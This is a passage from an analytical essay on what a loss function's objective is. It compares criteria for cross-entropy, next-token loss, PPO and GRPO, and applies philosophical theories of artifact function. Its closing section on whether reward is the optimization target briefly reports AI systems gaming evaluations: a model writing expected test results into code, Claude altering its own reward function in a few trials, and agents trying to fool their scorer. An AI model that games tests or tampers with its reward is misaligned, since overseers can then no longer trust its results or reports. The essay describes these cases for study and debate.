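If $F$ were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to $\theta_1$. The first derivative is $\gamma$ times the second, so for $\gamma < 1$ no function has $F$ as its gradient. Even so, the update makes both right actions more likely. We could loosen the criterion to allow any function that the update increases, but then every function that increases in both parameters would qualify, and the criterion would again admit too many functions.

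In another of their examples, the implied objective exists but runs opposite to the total reward. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing the first of two actions in every state, and $\gamma$ is zero. The average update is $-2p(1-p)$, which is the gradient of $-2p$, while the total reward is $198p - 99$. Training therefore drives the policy towards the worst possible return, which an engineer would call a bug even though training has succeeded by the update criterion.

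These results apply to updates whose samples come from the current policy, not to PPO's surrogate on a fixed batch, which does have a gradient. They also make no difference when a program treats a whole answer as a single action, because there are no later steps to discount.

### The quantity used for selection

The other rival view is that the objective is the quantity people use to choose among trained models when they select checkpoints and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). *Switchcraft* trains on cross-entropy but uses accuracy to decide when to stop, so its objective would be accuracy. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) searches for better mirror-learning surrogates, optimizing for the policy's return after a fixed number of rounds, so its objective would be that return.

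This criterion often identifies the quantity that designers name, and it can explain why they discard a model with a lower training loss. But it doesn't identify an objective for a single run with fixed settings if the team keeps the last checkpoint. It also implies that two teams could run identical code and keep the same parameters but have different objectives, because one looked at accuracy and the other at validation loss. Selection usually has much less influence than the gradient updates. Picking one of 40 checkpoints conveys at most 5.3 bits of information about the target, while the updates set every parameter.

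### Four methods compared

The table applies the three criteria to four methods. The GRPO entries assume rewards of 0 and 1, large groups and one update per batch. The last column gives typical choices, which vary between teams.

| | Consistency | Expected update | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for classification | Accuracy and every cost-weighted error, given a suitable threshold | Average cross-entropy over the examples as sampled | Validation accuracy or validation loss |
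| Next-token loss | The distribution of the text; other targets depend on the decoder | Average next-token loss on the chosen mixture | Validation loss or benchmark scores |
| PPO | No target for one round; expected return for an idealized sequence of rounds | A new clipped surrogate for each batch; across batches, possibly no function | Average reward on new runs |
| GRPO | Every increasing function of the pass rate | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | Pass@1 or pass@$N$ on held-out questions |

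The criteria disagree because they apply to different points in training. Consistency concerns the optimum, where many targets agree, so it tends to count too many of them as the objective. The expected update concerns each step toward the optimum, where those targets imply different updates. Selection compares finished models, none of which is at the optimum.

This explains the CIFAR-10 run in the classification row, where Soudry and colleagues found that validation loss rose while validation error fell slightly. Selecting by accuracy would keep a later checkpoint than selecting by validation loss. Consistency is no reason to prefer either checkpoint, because it implies nothing about a model whose expected loss is still some way above the minimum.

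The loss used to update a model can differ from the measure used to select a checkpoint. Training of OLMo-1B continued on next-token loss, but a team that chose a checkpoint by how well the model followed instructions after fine-tuning would have kept an earlier one.

In PPO's row, which looks the most divided, expected return still appears in some form under all three criteria. An idealized sequence of rounds converges to it, the first update on each batch follows its gradient if the code handles discounting correctly, and teams compare runs by an estimate of it.

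With GRPO, the criteria can disagree even about two models and two questions. In the earlier example, model A has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01, and model B has 0.45 on both. A has the slightly higher average pass rate, so a team that selects by pass@1 would choose it. B has the higher average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, the function that the updates ascend, at 1.47 against 1.35. Consistency doesn't determine which model is better, since it implies only that a model with a pass rate of 1 on both questions would be best on either measure.

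## What a loss function is for: theories of artifact function

Philosophers have asked what makes driving nails a hammer's function when a hammer can also hold down papers. People make and use loss functions for a purpose too, which consistency, the expected update and selection don't directly address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have already extended the idea of an abstract artifact from symphonies to software.

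### The designer's intention

The simplest theory is that an artifact has the function its designer intends. In the philosopher Karen Neander's version, an object has the function of producing an effect if someone chooses it because they believe or hope it will produce that effect. A person who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function.

On this theory, cross-entropy in a spam filter is for reducing mistakes if that is why the engineer chose it. Next-token loss is for producing whatever the developers want from a language model, today usually a useful assistant. PPO's clipped objective is for training policies that earn high rewards using ordinary gradient steps, because Schulman and colleagues designed it to do that.

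A designer's intention alone isn't enough to give an artifact its function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result isn't a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never make one. Similarly, a loss that returns 7 for every answer isn't for making models honest, even if its designer intended it to be.

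The intention theory also leaves out useful effects that nobody intended. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity although no member intends this. Engineers trained linear classifiers on cross-entropy long before Soudry and colleagues proved that minimizing it by gradient descent on separable data leads to the maximum-margin boundary. The theory can't count this effect among the loss's functions, even if it is part of why the classifiers worked. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the reliance on makers' intentions "fatally flawed".

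### Justified use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, keep the intentions but require evidence. They start from the *use plan*, a series of actions with one or more objects that leads to a goal, such as filling a filter with coffee grounds and pouring water into the pot. Relative to a plan, a person may ascribe a capacity to an object as its function under three conditions:

- The person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
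- The person can justify both beliefs.
- The person has passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or has received the plan and been told that its designer holds them.

The plan for a spam filter is to train it on cross-entropy and then block every message that scores above some threshold. Bayes consistency helps justify this plan if the model is flexible and the data are plentiful. If the filter is linear, the engineer needs other evidence, such as the error rate on held-out messages. Experiments that relate next-token loss to task scores provide most of the justification for using that loss. The plan for the clipped objective includes drawing new samples after every round. Without that step, nobody could justify believing that the plan leads to the highest return.

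An object can have several functions because functions depend on the plans people have for using it. Houkes and Vermaas note that aspirin is a painkiller when people take an occasional high dose and a blood thinner when they take a low dose every day. Similarly, cross-entropy is for accuracy when the plan ends with a threshold of 0.5, and for protecting legitimate mail when the plan ends with a threshold of 0.999. Unlike the consistency criterion, a use plan picks out only the targets that somebody is pursuing.

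It also excludes side effects. A car is for transport, not for making noise, because only transport plays a part in the plan. Similarly, unlimited growth of a classifier's scores plays no part in the plan for a spam filter.

*Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2010) covers material objects and sets aside theories and models, so applying its theory to a loss function extends it a little beyond its original scope. But engineers use training code for practical purposes, much as they use other tools.

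### Causal role

Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), defines a part's function by how it helps explain what a larger system can do, without appealing to intentions. The function of $x$ in a system $s$ is to do $F$, relative to an explanation of some capacity of $s$, if $x$ can do $F$ in $s$ and the explanation correctly appeals to this ability. On an assembly line, for example, a worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes the product.

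A training program resembles an assembly line. One part draws examples, the model produces outputs, the loss compares them with the labels, and the optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. The function of cross-entropy is to supply gradients that improve the classifier. Suppose a spam filter gives a legitimate message a spam probability of 0.999. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the filter's score is 0.999, while the slope of the Brier score is only 0.004. The true probabilities minimize both losses, but the gradient from cross-entropy is about 250 times as large for this mistake.

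Next-token loss has the same role, with a correct answer at every token. In PPO, the clip helps the program reuse a batch of samples. If the program uses each batch only once, the clip does nothing, so it has no function in that system.

One could also explain how a training program heats a room, and calculating the loss contributes to that too. Cummins replies that such an analysis is interesting only to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and the parts are organized in a complex way. By that standard the heat is uninteresting, since it is just the sum of what the parts give off. But the analysis would work just as well for a program that trained a filter to block the wrong messages. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that a causal role isn't a purpose, since clouds produce rain in the water cycle without being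 *for* anything.

### What earlier copies did

In Millikan's own theory, an item's function depends on its history. Roughly, an item has $F$ as a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier items that did $F$ and exists partly because they did $F$. An item can also have a *derived* proper function, which comes from whatever produced it. For example, the function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends. A can opener of a completely new design derives its function from its designer's intention, so it is for opening cans even if it doesn't work.

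Beth Preston's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, keeps the history of copying but drops derived functions. Preston argues that intentions have a history too, because people form the intention to make plates in cultures that already have plates. Preston uses Cummins's causal roles to explain other uses, such as putting a plate under a flowerpot.

On these theories, the function of a loss is to produce whatever results led people to copy it from earlier projects. For cross-entropy in classification, the main result was probably accurate classifiers. For next-token loss, the main result today is capable language models. Counting how often a loss is copied doesn't show why people copied it, since someone may use a loss only because it is the default in a software library. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that biological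 fitness has no counterpart in culture, and recommends studying how people reproduce and use things.

It can be hard to tell which part of a program made it successful. Other researchers adopted PPO because it earned high rewards, but Engstrom and colleagues traced most of its advantage over TRPO to details of the code. Those rewards count toward the function of PPO's clip only if the clip helped to earn them. It did in the original tests, where training with neither clipping nor a penalty did far worse. So the clip is plausibly for preventing destructive updates, and the whole program is for earning reward.

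### A penalty that doesn't restrain the model

A theory of function should allow for things that don't work, since a broken television is still a television. This is one of four tests Houkes and Vermaas set for such theories. Suppose an engineer adds the K1 estimate of a KL penalty to the loss and lets the software differentiate it. The penalty's gradient is zero on average, so it doesn't keep the model near the reference, and most engineers would say it fails to do its job.

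The intention theory agrees with them, because the engineer meant the penalty to restrain the model.

Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by pointing out that designers make mistakes, so a standard plan may be ineffective. The engineer had a reasonable justification for the plan, because K1 equals the KL divergence on average and differentiating a loss usually gives the right gradient. Someone who has read Tang and Munos's proof can no longer justify the plan. They can still say that the penalty doesn't do what the standard plan requires, but they have no grounds for ascribing the function to it anew.

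On Cummins's theory, the penalty has no such function to fail at, because an item must be able to perform any function it has. Cummins concedes in a note that people may properly say that something is for preventing accidents even if it can't prevent them, but only if they are referring to somebody's intention. The penalty could even have the unwelcome causal role of destabilizing training. It still adds noise to individual updates, and Shah and colleagues found that training with it was unstable. If the noise was the cause, the penalty would have that role in an explanation of how such runs fail.

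For the theories based on copying, the answer depends on what counts as a copy. Programs that subtract K1 from the reward do restrain their models. If the penalty in the loss is a copy of the penalty in those programs, it is a defective copy of something that works, like a can opener that won't open cans. If it is a separate kind of thing, no earlier copy of it ever worked. Millikan could still give it a derived function, based on the engineer's intention. Preston could not, and would face the problem of *phantom functions*, which belong to things that can never perform them, such as fertility talismans. Engineers usually repair the penalty by keeping the same estimate and moving it to the reward, which favors treating it as a defective copy.

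### From compression to assistants

Next-token loss is older than the assistants that people now build with it. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. Predictability matters for compression, because a program can store a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if its model gives the text probability $p$. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, 1,000 tokens take about 361 bytes.

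From the 1970s, researchers in speech recognition used the same kind of prediction to choose between phrases that sound alike. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognize speech", but the language model makes "recognize speech" 100 times as probable. The system then writes "recognize speech".

| Use | What people do with the probabilities | Main role of the loss |
|---|---|---|
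| Compression | Give likely texts shorter codes | Measures the size of the file |
| Early speech recognition | Choose between similar-sounding phrases | Compares language models |
| Assistants | Sample answers, after further training | Supplies gradients |

Early speech recognizers estimated probabilities mostly by counting word sequences, so nobody had to differentiate the loss. Its causal role changed when neural networks replaced the counts, and researchers still used some of those networks for speech recognition. On Cummins's theory, then, the function of the loss changed well before anyone used it to build a general assistant.

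On the intention theory, the function changed as soon as a developer had an assistant in mind. Houkes and Vermaas would also let it change quickly, once somebody had communicated a justified plan. Their example is the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell developed to help people who were hard of hearing. They count Bell as a designer, along with the later engineers who adapted it for general communication and the parents who use it to listen to a sleeping child.

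Another of the four tests is to separate lasting functions from passing ones, which is hard if every new use creates a function. Houkes and Vermaas separate them by whether a plan has become socially established. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to an earlier version of their theory, Preston argues that it fails this test, as do other theories that rely on intention without reproduction.

On Millikan's theory, helping users was at first only a derived function of the loss, because the first team to build an assistant from a next-token model had no earlier assistants whose success could explain its choice of loss. It became a direct function when other teams adopted the loss because those assistants had worked. Artiga counts an effect as a paradigm case of function only if people intend it *and* have reproduced the artifact because of it. Building assistants now meets both conditions,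 but restraining a model by putting K1 in the loss is only intended, unless we count earlier penalties that worked as its ancestors.

### Designers who disagree

Tajwar and colleagues developed MaxRL to approximate training on $\log p$, which they consider the right objective for questions with checkable answers. A developer who cares only about the average pass rate might still choose MaxRL, because it also beat GRPO on that measure.

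If function depends on intention alone, MaxRL has one function for its inventors and another for this developer. Choosing between them requires deciding whose intention counts, and Houkes and Vermaas note that intention theories leave this open. On their own theory, both functions are legitimate, each relative to a different plan, but plans that nobody can justify are ruled out. For example, MaxRL isn't for estimating how often each of several acceptable answers occurs in human writing, because the checker accepts them all equally.

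The inventors and the developer could agree completely about MaxRL's causal role, which is to weight each question by roughly $1/p$. The history of how others copy the method might eventually support one side, but it dates from 2026 and much of that history is still to come. Even then, if both quantities improve in the same experiments, it may be impossible to tell which improvement led others to adopt the method.

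### What the trained system pursues

People can use a loss for one purpose while its updates move the model toward something slightly different, as happens with GRPO. A loss's function is also distinct from any goals the trained system may have. For example, a spam filter's loss has a function even though the filter has no goals.

The best-known dispute about reward involves all three questions. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the researcher Alex Turner under the name TurnTrout, makes two claims about methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. One is that the agents they train won't come to value their reward signal above all else. An agent that did would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

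Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself. TurnTrout argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as putting the trash away. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't care mainly about spreading their genes.

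This claim doesn't affect the direction of the updates. REINFORCE's average update still increases the expected return, whatever the agent comes to value.

TurnTrout also claims that the function of reward is to change the network, not to express how good an outcome is, and this claim extends to loss signals. It is right about reward's causal role, because in the policy gradient the reward is only a number that multiplies a gradient. Designers also sometimes reward intermediate steps just to guide learning, without valuing those steps for themselves. But engineers who rank finished policies by their average return do use reward to express which outcomes are better, so the same number can serve both purposes.

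One critic accepted that a trained policy doesn't necessarily act to maximize reward, but pointed out that the researchers who develop these methods do want to maximize it, and also want the methods to be efficient and work on many tasks. This reply concerns the function of reward, so it is compatible with TurnTrout's claim about the agents' goals. But it counts against the claim that reward expresses no objective, at least if function depends on intentions or use plans.

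Another critic disputed the claim about agents' goals, using an example in which an agent chooses between two levers and only one gives a reward. If the experimenter swaps the levers after training, a simple network with no input keeps choosing the old one. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards can learn to switch after about five failures, with no further change to its parameters. So policy-gradient training can produce a system that adjusts its own behavior to get more reward. But the example involves no task apart from the reward, so it can't show whether such a system would choose the task or the reward.

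In a later essay, TurnTrout stands by the original claims and distinguishes pursuing reward for its own sake from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program. TurnTrout reports that Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials in one Anthropic experiment. TurnTrout also concedes a mistake and now considers reward-seeking more likely than they did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins and training could strengthen their reasoning about it.

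The Anthropic result is weak evidence about newer systems. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool their scorer in 2026 are a more recent case, but they were taking a test, and an agent can try to pass a test without valuing a reward signal. Their written reasoning may not show whether they valued reward. As TurnTrout notes, a model that writes about getting a higher reward may value reward itself, want it for some other goal, or just mean doing the task well.
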